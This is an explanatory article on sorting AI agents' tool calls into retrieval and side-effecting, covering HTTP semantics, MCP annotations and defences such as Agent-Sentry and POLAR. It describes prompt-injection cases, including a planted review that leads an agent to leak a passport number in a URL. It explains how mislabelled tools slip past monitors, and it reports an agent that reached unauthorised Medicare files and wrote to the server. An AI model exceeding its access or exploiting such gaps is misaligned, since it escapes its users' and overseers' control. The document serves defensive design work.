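# Deciding whether an AI agent's web or API call only reads or also changes something

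## What the label means and what depends on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by using other software to open web pages, query databases, send messages and fill in forms. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary code then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. For example, a tool call might name `open_page` and supply an address, or name `send_email` and supply a recipient, a subject and a body.

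Many safeguards for agents start by sorting tool calls into two kinds. A retrieval call fetches information and is designed to change nothing outside the agent. A side-effecting call changes something outside the agent, such as a database record, an inbox, or an account balance. An operator can then let retrieval calls run unattended and hold side-effecting calls for a further check, so the agent's safety and speed both depend on the label.

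Agents have different tools, so the labels can't be written down once for all of them. One browser tool has a function `navigate` and another has `goto`. A general-purpose tool may have a single function, `http_request`, that can do the work of all the others depending on its arguments, and an agent with a command line can reach the same website without any of these. A check written for one set of function names will miss the same operation under another name. The builder therefore has to normalise the calls first, mapping different names and arguments onto one shared set of labels. `navigate` and `goto` should get the same label, but two calls to `http_request` may need different ones, since one might fetch a timetable and the other cancel a ticket. Strictly, the label belongs to the call and not to the tool, and labelling whole tools is a shortcut that works when each tool does one thing.

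An invented hotel-booking site will supply examples. An agent has to book a room there for two nights, and it makes four calls:

1. Open a page. The agent calls `open_page` with the address of a hotel's description, and the browser sends a GET request, the ordinary web request for a document.
2. Send a search by POST. The agent sends the dates and the number of guests in the body of a POST request, the kind that many web forms use, and gets back a list of free rooms.
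3. Click "Continue". The call contains nothing but a reference to a button on the current page. The button may merely show the next step, or it may also make the site hold the room for fifteen minutes.
4. Submit the booking form. The agent sends the guest's name and card details, and the site records a reservation and charges the card.

Opening the page and running the search look like retrieval, submitting the form clearly isn't, and clicking "Continue" could be either. It is harder to explain what these judgments are based on.

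### Safe and idempotent requests

HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, had a version of this distinction before language-model agents existed. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022; RFC 9110) calls a request method safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe in this sense.

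Whether a request is safe depends on what the client asks for, and Fielding and colleagues expressly allow the server to make changes the client didn't request. For example, most servers append every request to a log file. This changes state and could even fill the disk and crash the server, but the request still counts as safe because the client never asked for the log entry. They also count a GET request as safe when a user sends it by following an advertisement, even though it will often charge the advertiser's account.

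The HTTP standard defines safety by what a request is meant to do because HTTP hides how a service works behind a uniform interface. The protocol therefore can't be defined by what happens inside the service. The standard can only specify the syntax, the intent of a message and the expected behaviour of whoever receives it. Someone labelling agent calls wants to know their effects, but the method indicates only their intent. The two usually agree, but some content-editing software deletes a page whenever anyone fetches an address ending in "page?do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to disable such an action for safe methods, but an agent's builder can't make other people's websites comply.

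Idempotence is a different property from safety. Fielding and colleagues call a method idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. Let *s* be the state of the server and *f* the change that the client asks for. The request is safe if *f*(*s*) = *s* for every *s*, and idempotent if *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every *s*. Every safe request is therefore idempotent, because applying *f* a second time also leaves the state unchanged.

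An idempotent call can still change something. If the agent deletes booking 4711, the site no longer has that booking, and repeating the deletion changes nothing more. So *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*), but *f*(*s*) differs from *s* if the booking existed before the first deletion. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods, therefore records the two properties separately. It lists GET as both safe (read-only) and idempotent, and DELETE as idempotent but not safe. A builder who takes "idempotent" to mean "harmless" will let the agent delete things unattended.

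POST guarantees neither safety nor idempotence, so the method alone doesn't distinguish the booking site's search from its booking form, even though the search asks for no change and can be repeated without harm. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft standard, defines a new method for such requests that takes its input in the body, as POST does, but is explicitly safe and idempotent. Even without QUERY, knowledge about an individual endpoint can override the method. The HTTP standard lets a client treat a particular POST as repeatable if it knows, through design or configuration, that the request is safe for that resource.

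Both definitions also consider only effects on the server, which is too narrow for agents. When the HTTP working group considered adding the words "on the server" to the definition of idempotence, Mougin (2013) objected on its mailing list that the intended effect of a request may reach far beyond the server, so a method could be idempotent for the server's state but not for the rest of the world. He thought the definition of safety was faulty for a similar reason. The 2022 text includes the words anyway. They may be enough for a protocol, which can hardly set rules for the rest of the world, but for an agent the relevant state is everything outside the agent. Suppose the booking site has a link that resends a confirmation. Clicking it twice may leave the reservation unchanged but put two more emails in the hotel manager's inbox.

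### Two sets of labels

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that inspects an agent's tool calls as it runs, and sorts tools into retrieval and action. Retrieval tools read data from external sources without modifying them. The paper defines action tools in two ways. In the description of the system, they "produce externally observable effects", such as changes to a third-party service or to persistent storage. In the formal notation, they "perform irreversible side effects".

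Their examples are sending and deleting email, which satisfy both the observability and the irreversibility wording (provided deletion bypasses the bin), and that may be why the difference is easy to overlook. Putting an item in a basket, saving a draft, moving a calendar entry and holding a room for fifteen minutes satisfy only the first. All are observable from outside, but the user can undo them or, for the room, wait for the hold to lapse. The irreversibility wording therefore leaves these calls without a label, since they aren't actions under it and aren't retrieval either, because they modify data. A builder who adopts the scheme has to pick one wording, and observability is the better choice for deciding which calls to examine because it leaves no such gap. Once a call is known to have an effect, the builder can ask separately whether the user can undo it.

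Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, build that further question into the labels. In EffectWorld, their simulated environment for training and testing small language models, every office or shopping tool has one of four effect labels. A pure tool computes its result from its arguments alone, such as turning "next Friday" into a date. A read tool looks at state without changing it. A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later. A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo, by removing data, reaching other people or moving money.

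Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish write calls from destructive ones by their consequences, not their mechanism. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but they class it as destructive because the recipients have read it. Placing an order is destructive because it spends money, while adding to the cart or changing the delivery address is a write. This seems right as a guide to how much care a call deserves, but it makes labelling harder because the consequences depend on facts that aren't in the function's name. For example, deleting an event is destructive in EffectWorld, but the same operation would be a write in a calendar that lets users restore deleted events for thirty days.

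EffectWorld tools also declare an idempotence flag and a footprint. The flag records whether repeating a call leaves the same state as making it once, and it varies independently of the effect. For example, cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, while adding an item to the cart is a non-destructive write that is not idempotent, because repeating it adds a second item. The footprint lists the resources that the tool reads and writes, as patterns over its arguments. The footprint of `update_event` covers only the event whose number it receives, while that of `find_events` covers reading all events.

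Applied to the booking site, the schemes come out as follows.

| Call | What the client asks for | Agent-Sentry's labels | EffectWorld's effects | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a page | a document | retrieval | read | yes |
| Send a search by POST | a list of rooms | retrieval | read | yes, though POST does not guarantee it |
| Click "Continue", next step only | the next step of the form | retrieval | read | yes |
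| Click "Continue", with a hold on the room | the next step and a temporary hold | action if observability counts, no label if irreversibility counts | write | depends on how the site treats a second hold |
| Submit the booking form | a reservation and a payment | action | destructive | no, unless the site recognises duplicates |

The two rows for "Continue" describe the same tool call, so its name and arguments can't distinguish them. Such a call is ambiguous, and its label depends on evidence from elsewhere.

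### What a read/write label leaves out

Every request sends data to somebody's server, such as a page address, search terms or the contents of a form, whatever the request does there. Suppose a hotel review contains a planted sentence telling the agent to open a certain page and append the guest's passport number to the address. This is prompt injection, in which text in content the agent reads makes the agent follow it as an instruction. The resulting call is a GET, which is safe and idempotent by the standard's definitions. It asks for no change anywhere, so any scheme that classifies calls by whether they change state will label it retrieval, even though it sends the passport number to the server.

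It is better to record what data leaves with a call, and who receives it, in a separate field than to count disclosure as a side effect. Every web search discloses its terms to the search engine, so counting disclosure would make every search side-effecting, and the label would no longer distinguish calls that only read from calls that change something. The HTTP standard gives another reason to keep the two apart. Fielding and colleagues warn that a form using GET puts what the user typed into the address, where sensitive data may not belong, and they suggest POST as the alternative in some such cases. A careful site may therefore send its searches by POST to protect its users. A classifier that looks only at the method will label those searches as side-effecting, but will label GET searches as read-only even when they expose sensitive data in the address.

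Reversibility also deserves its own field. EffectWorld's four effects form a scale on which reversibility separates write from destructive. This suits policies such as "confirm before any destructive call", but the scale can mark only changes of state as irreversible. A disclosure is about as irreversible as anything an agent does, and it can happen on a read. The footprints don't record disclosures, because they list the resources a call reads and writes, not the data it discloses. Reversibility can also change while the operation stays the same. For example, a guest may be able to cancel a booking free of charge until Thursday but not on Friday. With a separate field, the call's reversibility can follow the site's terms while its label remains "side-effecting".

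The argument against separate fields is that each extra one adds a chance of error, and that rules are easier to write for a single scale. A single scale may well be enough for a closed set of eighteen office tools, the size of EffectWorld's training domain, but it is less likely to be enough on the open web. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface through which agents discover and call tools, already has partly separate fields, with advisory flags for read-only, destructive, idempotent and open-world tools.

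No field of this kind settles whether the agent was entitled to make the call. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Reading the files was unauthorised in itself, but the agent also created a small test file on the server, according to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

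### Who uses the label, and for what

The most familiar use of the label is in approval prompts. The HTTP standard recommends that a browser distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it offers actions to a user, so that the user knows about an unsafe action before it happens. EffectWorld has a stricter rule, under which an agent must propose any destructive call and wait for confirmation before making it. Kovalenko and Redchych check compliance by replaying the recorded calls against the declared effects, without a human grader or a second model. On one test set, they counted 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends by a base model that had not been trained for the task. Training helped, but the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. By default, the model saw each tool's name, description and parameters but not its effect, so it had learned to associate asking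 with the names. An effect label helps only if the model sees it or code outside the model enforces it.

Whether an agent can safely retry a request depends on whether the request is idempotent. If the connection drops after the agent submits a booking form, the agent cannot tell whether the site received it, and trying again may book a second room. The HTTP standard advises clients not to automatically retry a request that uses a non-idempotent method unless they know that the request itself is idempotent or that the original never took effect. It forbids proxies from automatically retrying non-idempotent requests. Li (2026), cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, found that frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes in which the outcome of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

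Caching, which means reusing a stored answer instead of asking again, requires that the call only reads and that the relevant data hasn't changed since the answer was stored. Most web caches handle only GET and HEAD requests. Footprints let a builder be more precise and treat a repeated `find_events` as redundant unless some call has written to an event since the last one.

Footprints also determine which calls can run in parallel. Kovalenko and Redchych take the rule from compiler theory, where it determines which pieces of code can be reordered. If call *a* reads resources *R*ₐ and writes *W*ₐ, and call *b* reads *R*_b and writes *W*_b, the two can run together when *W*ₐ shares nothing with *R*_b or *W*_b, and *W*_b shares nothing with *R*ₐ. Two searches can always run together, but a calendar search and a change to one of that calendar's events can't, because the search result depends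 on which runs first. A plain read/write label gives a cruder rule, under which reads can overlap with other reads and every other call must run alone. This is slower but sound.

Speculative execution is more demanding. The system runs a call before it knows whether the task will need the result, to save time if it does, so the call must be harmless even if the result is never used. Browsers work this way when they fetch a page before the user clicks its link, and Fielding and colleagues give such pre-fetching as one reason for having safe methods. Loading three hotel pages ahead of time is harmless, but pressing "Continue" on all three may make three rooms unavailable to other customers.

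The same passage of the standard gives another purpose, which is to let client software restrict the automated use of unsafe methods while it processes untrusted content. This closely resembles a defence against prompt injection, and such defences depend on the label more than any other use does.

### Agent-Sentry, and the two kinds of error

Agent-Sentry records whether the value of each argument in each tool call came from the user's own prompt, a trusted source such as the user's contact list, or an untrusted one such as incoming email. Sequeira and colleagues argue that an injected action will always contain at least one value from an untrusted source, however cleverly the attacker words the instruction. The agent's own model reports these origins, and because that report may be wrong, the system checks it against the text the agent has read.

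Each proposed action then passes through up to three layers. The first compares the pattern of origins and preceding calls with earlier runs and returns allow, block or ambiguous. Sequeira and colleagues built one version of this layer as a trained classifier with 17 input features and another as a set of rules over eleven hand-written detectors. The second layer checks ambiguous actions against an allowlist of values, such as recipients and account numbers, that earlier legitimate runs have used. It allows an action if the value is known and comes from a trusted source. In the third layer, a language model compares any remaining action with the user's request. Suppose the user has said "pay the bill" and the file contains an unfamiliar account number. The origin is untrusted and the value is new, but the user asked for the payment, so the model should allow it. If the file also contains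 a line with instructions to use a different account, the model should block the payment. Sequeira and colleagues concede that a forged invoice that looks like any other can get past all three layers.

The tests used recordings of seven agents in banking, travel, shopping and similar settings, covering 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks. With the trained classifier, the system let through 96.4% of the benign runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks, and only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. The rule-based version let through 89.3% of the benign runs and blocked 95.3% of the attacks.

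Those figures come from runs held out of the same collection that the system learned from. When Sequeira and colleagues applied the fitted system to the original tasks of two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the classifier version still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of benign runs, and fewer than half for the shopping agent. The paper's abstract reports 95.1% and 94.3% on these benchmarks, but those figures are for the rule-based version, fitted and evaluated on the same recordings. The researchers justify this as matching what rival systems get from their hand-written policies. On held-out recordings, the rule-based version reached 87.1% and 93.2%, which better indicate how it would perform on new tasks.

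All of these results assume correct labels. Agent-Sentry evaluates only action tools at run time. It treats untrusted retrieval tools as the way injections get in, but lets calls to them pass. If someone mislabels a side-effecting tool as retrieval, an error called a missed side effect, calls to it never reach the pattern check, the allowlist or the judge. The block rate for attacks through that tool is then zero rather than 96.8%, and improving the three layers won't raise it. Even if few tools are mislabelled, an attacker who finds one can keep using it. The passport number in the web address also escapes these checks, but in that case the label is correct and the problem is the missing field.

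The opposite error, a false alarm, is labelling a retrieval call as side-effecting. In Agent-Sentry, this sends a harmless call through unnecessary checks. The pattern check and the allowlist together add less than ten milliseconds to a run, and the judge takes 1.2 seconds when used. More seriously, the system may block the call and with it the user's task, and the 64.4% suggests that this would not be rare on unfamiliar tasks.

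Elsewhere, a false alarm mostly wastes time. The agent may refetch a page it could have taken from a cache, run two searches one after the other instead of at once, or give up on a read it could have retried. A missed side effect can lead to a double booking after a retry or an unwanted booking after a speculative click. With caching, a new booking may never be made, because the system returns the stored confirmation of an earlier one instead of submitting the form.

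Missing a side effect is usually a worse mistake than raising a false alarm. It is also harder to notice, because users complain when an agent is blocked or slow but not when a call goes unchecked. Frequent false alarms are still a problem, though. If an agent opens fifty pages to make one booking and asks for approval each time, the user will have clicked "yes" fifty times before the booking form appears, and may well click it again without reading.

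## Side-effect flags and labels inferred from documentation

The easiest evidence to get about a tool is what its author declares. When an agent connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. Since March 2025, the protocol has also let authors add tool annotations, four true-or-false flags about what a tool does. A classifier can read them before the first call, without analysing any code.

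### Four flags and what an omission means

In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the protocol's maintainers give each flag's meaning, the value a client should assume if the author omits it, and an example of how a client might use it.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Value if omitted | Possible use when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false | skip the confirmation prompt |
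| `destructiveHint` | the tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true | show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside parties, not a closed domain | true | treat the output as untrusted |

By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

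Two of the defaults are false and two are true. In many programming languages, a missing field counts as false in a condition, so code can misread the two defaults that are true. Code that shows a warning "if `destructiveHint`" will show none for an unannotated tool, although the client should assume that the tool is destructive. The same mistake makes an unannotated tool appear to have no contact with outside parties.

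Omitting `readOnlyHint` gives the same value as setting it to false, but the two are different evidence. An author who sets it to false is stating that the tool changes something, so a builder can label the tool side-effecting without checking further. An omission may mean only that the author never filled in the field. An unannotated `search_rooms` could well be a plain search, so a builder should look for other evidence. The normalised record should therefore store each flag as true, false or omitted, and defaults should be applied only when the client has to decide.

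The word "destructive" also has more than one meaning. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and on a plain reading a hotel booking is additive because it creates a reservation. Kovalenko and Redchych would call the same booking destructive because it spends money. A client that warns only about tools with `destructiveHint` set to true could therefore let an agent book the room and charge the card without warning. `readOnlyHint` is the right flag for deciding which calls to check, and `destructiveHint` can at most help rank the calls not marked read-only.

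`openWorldHint` comes closest to recording outward data flow, but it doesn't specify what data a call sends out. Its meaning also depends on the deployment, since "outside" may mean beyond the company network or beyond the user's own machine.

Suppose three servers each offer a `search_rooms` tool.

| Tool | What the client knows | Label | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | nothing, so all four defaults apply | ambiguous, counts as side-effecting | look for other evidence, and ask the user if there is none |
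| `readOnlyHint: true`, from a server that the operator trusts | a credible statement that the tool only reads | retrieval | run unattended, but treat the returned text as untrusted because `openWorldHint` defaults to true |
| `readOnlyHint: true`, from an unknown server | a statement that may be false | ambiguous, counts as side-effecting | same as for the unannotated tool |

The flag makes no difference in the last row because anyone who publishes a server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. But a client can accept a `readOnlyHint` of false even from an unknown server, because a lie would only cause a false alarm.

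### Hints and contracts

The people who designed the annotations debated this problem from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". In the same discussion, Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, especially those that describe how a tool operates.

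As a compromise, the resulting specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to distrust hints by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. A company that runs its own servers can still use the flags, and Hosmer's objection has little force there. But the specification doesn't help a client find out which servers deserve trust. According to the maintainers, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. A user who installs a server to find cheap hotels is therefore also treated as trusting its flags, probably without knowing that they exist.

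The maintainers propose testing whether a new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some authors get it wrong. If a flag is valuable only when it is true, its proposer wants a contract, which something other than the flag has to enforce, such as the authorisation layer or the runtime. `readOnlyHint` does rather badly on this test because its main use is to skip a confirmation, and the maintainers concede that skipping makes sense only if the client believes the flag.

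A read-only flag works better when access controls enforce it. Suppose the operator gives the booking server a database account that can read but not write. The database will then refuse any change, even if the flag is wrong, and the flag only spares the user some unnecessary prompts. Without such an account, a false flag leads directly to an unapproved change. The maintainers advise client developers to rely on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network rules, for safety guarantees and to use annotations as one input among several.

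In March 2026, clients made little use of the flags beyond confirmation prompts. The maintainers knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had switched on. Developers of autonomous agents tended to see confirmations as friction and relied on sandboxes. Companies wanted more annotations than the protocol offered.

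Five proposals for further annotations were open at the time, and several of them concern data rather than changes of state. They respond to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak the data if someone plants an instruction in the content. The risk of a leak from a tool that searches a user's email depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session, so no flag on the email tool alone can express it.

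### Other ways to declare effects

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes replacing MCP's optional hints with tags that every tool must have. One tag states whether the tool's capabilities are, for example, read-only, write-only, read-write or execute. Compulsory tags would prevent omissions, but a tool's author could still fill them in carelessly. An "unsure" value could help. The proposal already allows one for whether data is personal, and it can trigger a confirmation. For side effects, "unsure" would be more informative than a blank because it shows that the author considered the question. The proposal also still depends on trust in the tags. According to the paper, a company can probably rely on the tags of its own tools, but an open market would need something more, such as certification.

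*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software in which every tool has a single `mode` field set to read, write or commit. Read tools have no side effects, so an agent may call them speculatively. Write tools change state within the caller's own scope. Commit tools have effects that are irreversible or reach beyond that scope, such as publishing content to every shop in a chain, and always require a preview. Using a single field rules out a contradiction that MCP allows, where an author can mark one tool as both read-only and destructive. But the commit class includes both irreversible changes and reversible ones that affect other people, so treating them differently requires another field.

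The same design has a field for the components of an idempotency key, a value that lets a server recognise a repeated request. MCP's `idempotentHint` has no such detail. If the hotel's booking tool accepts a key, its author can mention it in the input schema or the description, but the four flags have no standard place for it. A client that reads only the flags will therefore miss that a retry with the same key is safe.

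### How many tools have annotations

Two censuses from the summer of 2026 counted how often developers use the MCP flags. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July and asked every server with a remote address for its tool list. Of these 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and most of the others failed to connect. The researchers collected 98,291 tools and recorded the same four flags that the maintainers had described in March, distinguishing flags explicitly set to false from flags left out.

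Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that users install and run on their own machines. He drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active ones published on npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, and tried once to start each, without fixing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 completed the opening exchange with the client, and these offered 2,766 tools.

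| Sample | Tools | Without any annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers, all | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Remote servers, without the largest publisher | about 54,000 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of npm servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |

The first two rows differ because one publisher, Pipeworx, contributed 45.0% of the remote tools and set all four flags on every one of them. The most common combination in the census was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It accounted for 39.9% of tools, but only 7.3% without Pipeworx, so it mostly came from that company's template. The higher coverage in the first row is therefore weak evidence of how authors in general set flags.

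The remaining gap between 47.2% and 58.8% is harder to explain. The samples cover different kinds of server, and each census could include only servers that responded. Chance may also explain more of the gap than one would expect from the number of tools. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated all of their tools, 122 annotated none, and no server fell in between. Authors thus decided once per server whether to annotate, so the sample contains 194 decisions rather than one for each of the 2,766 tools. With 194 servers, the share without annotations (63%) has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The margin for the share of tools is probably wider, because a single server supplied 300 of them.

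The share of tools without annotations also depends on how researchers choose servers. Afsar used the same instrument on 24 well-known servers he had picked by hand and found that only 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations. At the other extreme, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, which leaves 82% without. A builder should count the flags on the servers the agent will use before relying on any of these percentages.

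The risk flag, `destructiveHint`, also covers fewer tools than it appears to. Tool authors set it on 65.8% of the remote tools, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the flag meaningless. Trofimov and Novikov found an applicable value on only 12.9% of tools, and excluding the publisher Pipeworx lowers this only to 11.7%. The applicable flags marked just 3.1% of all tools as destructive. About three quarters of them therefore override the default assumption that a tool is destructive, marking it as one that changes something but destroys nothing, and accuracy matters most for these flags.

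Neither census can show whether the annotations are accurate, because both collected what servers declare and did not compare it with what the tools do. If a template marks thousands of tools as read-only, the counts would be the same whether it was right about all of them or wrong about many. Nobody can compute from these figures how many false alarms the pessimistic defaults would cause either, because that would require knowing how many of the unannotated tools only read.

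### Tools that do more than they say

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, come closer to measuring truthfulness. They compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools, from 2,214 Python servers, with what the tools' code does. Their detector collects a tool's code and the helper functions it calls, then asks a language model in one prompt whether the description and code are consistent, and in another whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, the detector uses a third prompt to have a model weigh the two explanations and decide.

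Of the 17,030 tools with a usable description, the detector flagged 1,907 as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of those tools and 9.93% of the whole collection. The most common fault was a description that listed functions the code lacks, which usually doesn't affect a read/write label. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of the flagged tools, or about 470 of them. For example, one tool was described as saving generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions. Another was described as converting a PDF locally, but it uploaded the PDF to an external service.

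The 24.8% is only a rough guide to how many tools are mislabelled. Shi and colleagues classified each tool by its main fault, so some tools with undeclared side effects are counted under other faults. One of these was described as executing SQL queries "safely" on a salary database, but it ran any SQL command it received and committed the result. But the side-effect category also includes heavy use of disk or processor time, which many read/write schemes wouldn't count, and it can include a weather tool that stores the user's queries in a history. Such a tool could still count as read-only under HTTP's definition of safety, because the client never asked for the history. A builder who cares about all effects outside the agent would count it as side-effecting.

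The detector may also miss more inconsistent tools than its reported accuracy suggests. The researchers checked 400 of its decisions by hand and report that it caught 97.5% of the inconsistent tools and that 96% of the tools it flagged were inconsistent. But their sample contained 200 flagged tools and 200 passed tools, whereas in the full collection the detector passed about eight times as many as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. If that rate holds for all the tools it passed, the detector missed nearly 380 inconsistent tools and caught about 83% of the total. This estimate rests on only five cases, but it suggests that more than the reported 11.2% of tools are inconsistent.

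Shi and colleagues compared the code with names, schemas and descriptions but did not examine the annotations, so these figures aren't error rates for `readOnlyHint`. A tool can have a vague description and a correct flag, or the reverse. Still, many of the mismatches probably arose without bad intent, for instance because someone changed the code and forgot to update the text, and the same can happen to a flag. The flags on the trusted server in the decision table may therefore be out of date even if its author is honest.

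Only 8.3% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the inconsistent tools. When a builder finds one misdescribed tool, it therefore makes sense to recheck the server's other tools before using their labels.

### Labels inferred by a language model

If a tool has no side-effect flag, a builder can have a language model label it. The model receives the tool's name, description and input schema, along with definitions of the possible labels, and returns a label with a reason. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives a prompt of this kind that also includes the tool's return values and possible errors, and has the model return several labels. In its examples, `read_a_note` gets the action label "READ" and low sensitivity, while `turn_on_camera` gets "EXECUTE" and high sensitivity. The note tool also gets a warning that its output may contain malicious text, so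 the prompt treats a call's effect separately from the danger of its output.

The approach scales well because the model needs only text. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, uses a language model to extract tool names and descriptions from the servers' README files for use in scoring how consequential the tools are. But the descriptions often lack detail. In the sample of 1,856 tools mentioned above, 65% of descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and only 7% included any security restriction or guidance against misuse. Among the Python tools that Shi and colleagues collected, 11.3% had no description at all. A model given only the name `process_data` and the description "Process some data" has no basis for choosing a label, so it should be able to answer "unclear".

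Inferring labels from documentation covers more tools, but it doesn't make a server's claims more trustworthy. Someone who can set a false flag can also write "this tool only reads" in the description, and a model that relies on that sentence will produce a false label. A description can even contain instructions to the model about which label to choose. A label inferred from an unknown server's documentation therefore should get no more trust than a flag from the same server. Inference is most useful for trusted servers whose authors left the flags out.

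Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, handle such labels cautiously. POLAR is a gate that blocks a state-changing call unless it can find a way to undo it. For this it needs to know how each tool's effects can be reversed, and it distinguishes five cases:

- another tool exactly undoes the change
- the change is reversible while some condition holds
- another tool compensates for it at a cost
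- the call uses up something that nobody can restore
- the call has an effect on an outside party, such as a sent message

A language model can draft these labels for a new tool from its documentation. The model is instructed to treat the documentation as untrusted data and ignore any hints in it about the correct label. The draft is provisional, and the gate does not use it until a human curator approves it.

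Once approved, a label becomes a score between 0 and 1. For compensation, the score is *w*(1 − *l*), where *w* is the curator's confidence in the label and *l* is the share lost in the reversal. Suppose `cancel_booking` compensates for `book_room`, with *w* = 0.95 and a small cancellation fee that the curator rates as *l* = 0.1. The score is 0.855, above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the gate lets the booking through. With a larger fee and *l* = 0.2, the score falls to 0.76 and the gate blocks the booking. The last two of the five cases always score 0. If undoing a sequence takes several steps, the weakest step determines the result.

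Kang and colleagues don't report how accurate the drafted labels are. The gate they tested used labels written by hand, and they say they didn't measure errors in those either. The gate's effect on performance doesn't show whether the labels were accurate. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, the gate raised the average task reward in eight of 18 combinations of model and setting. In the airline setting, the researchers also removed all the labels that could justify a change, so the gate blocked nearly every change. The reward still rose by about as much as with the full set of labels (0.087 against 0.080). The benefit may therefore have come from blocking changes in general rather than from correct labels.

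POLAR also depends on an earlier read/write label. Read-only tools have no reversibility labels, and the tested version recognised them from their metadata. The gate examines only calls to the other tools, so if a tool's metadata wrongly label it read-only, its calls pass unexamined, as in Agent-Sentry.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues report much stronger results for a related task in *PROVISO* (2026). PROVISO releases or blocks a proposed call based on the user's request, the tool schemas and the session history. On 707 test calls, it blocked 339 of 340 unsafe ones and only five of 367 benign ones, for an accuracy of 99.15%. These results don't supply the missing accuracy figure for side-effect labels, because a payment that the user asked for is side-effecting but safe, and a call that only reads someone's private files can be unsafe. Yan and colleagues also trained PROVISO on other calls from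 the same benchmark, so its accuracy on unfamiliar tools may be lower.

In related work on tools through which an attacker could inject instructions, human reviewers have assessed labels inferred from metadata. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes MCPSec, a system that flagged 143 such tools from their registration data alone. Reviewers found the external data source it named plausible in 96.5% of cases, but agreed with its rating of how well the tool cleans incoming text in only 76.9%. The paper distinguishes plausibility from accuracy because the reviewers worked from the same metadata and could not tell whether the code matched it. A builder who checks inferred side-effect labels by rereading the descriptions will also be unable to tell whether the code matches them.

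None of these results gives an error rate for read/write labels that a model infers from documentation, so builders have to measure it on their own tools. The study by Shi and colleagues does show that the wording of the prompt matters. When asked only whether the description and code were consistent, the model found 47% of the inconsistent tools in the hand-checked set; when asked only to look for inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. This effect is untested for side-effect labels, but it seems likely enough to justify not asking "Is this tool read-only?" on its own. Asking what the tool could change is better suited to a conservative default, and if the answers to the two questions disagree, that is a good reason to label the tool ambiguous.

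### When one tool does many things

A read-only flag on `http_request` can't be useful, even if its author is truthful and knows the code perfectly, because one flag has to cover every call. Let *f*ₐ(*s*) be the state outside the agent after a call with arguments *a*, where *s* is the state before the call. The tool is read-only only if *f*ₐ(*s*) = *s* for every *s* and every *a* that it accepts, so one set of arguments that changes something makes the flag false.

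If the author sets `readOnlyHint` to false, a client that asks before every side-effecting call will also ask before every page fetch. If the author sets it to true, the client will let the agent make a booking without asking. The author should choose false because the tool can have side effects, but that label doesn't help the client identify which calls have them.

The salary database tool has the same problem. It takes queries as strings in the same argument, whether they only read rows or delete them. With a more accurate description, the client would know that the tool can make changes, but not which calls make them.

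One remedy is to split the tool, for example into `run_select`, which connects through an account without write permission, and `run_update`. Each tool can then have a flag that is accurate for all its calls, and the account's permissions enforce the read-only one. This is the best solution for a builder who controls the server, but it is less practical for the web, where the agent's builder can separate fetching a page from sending a form but can't control what a site does in response.

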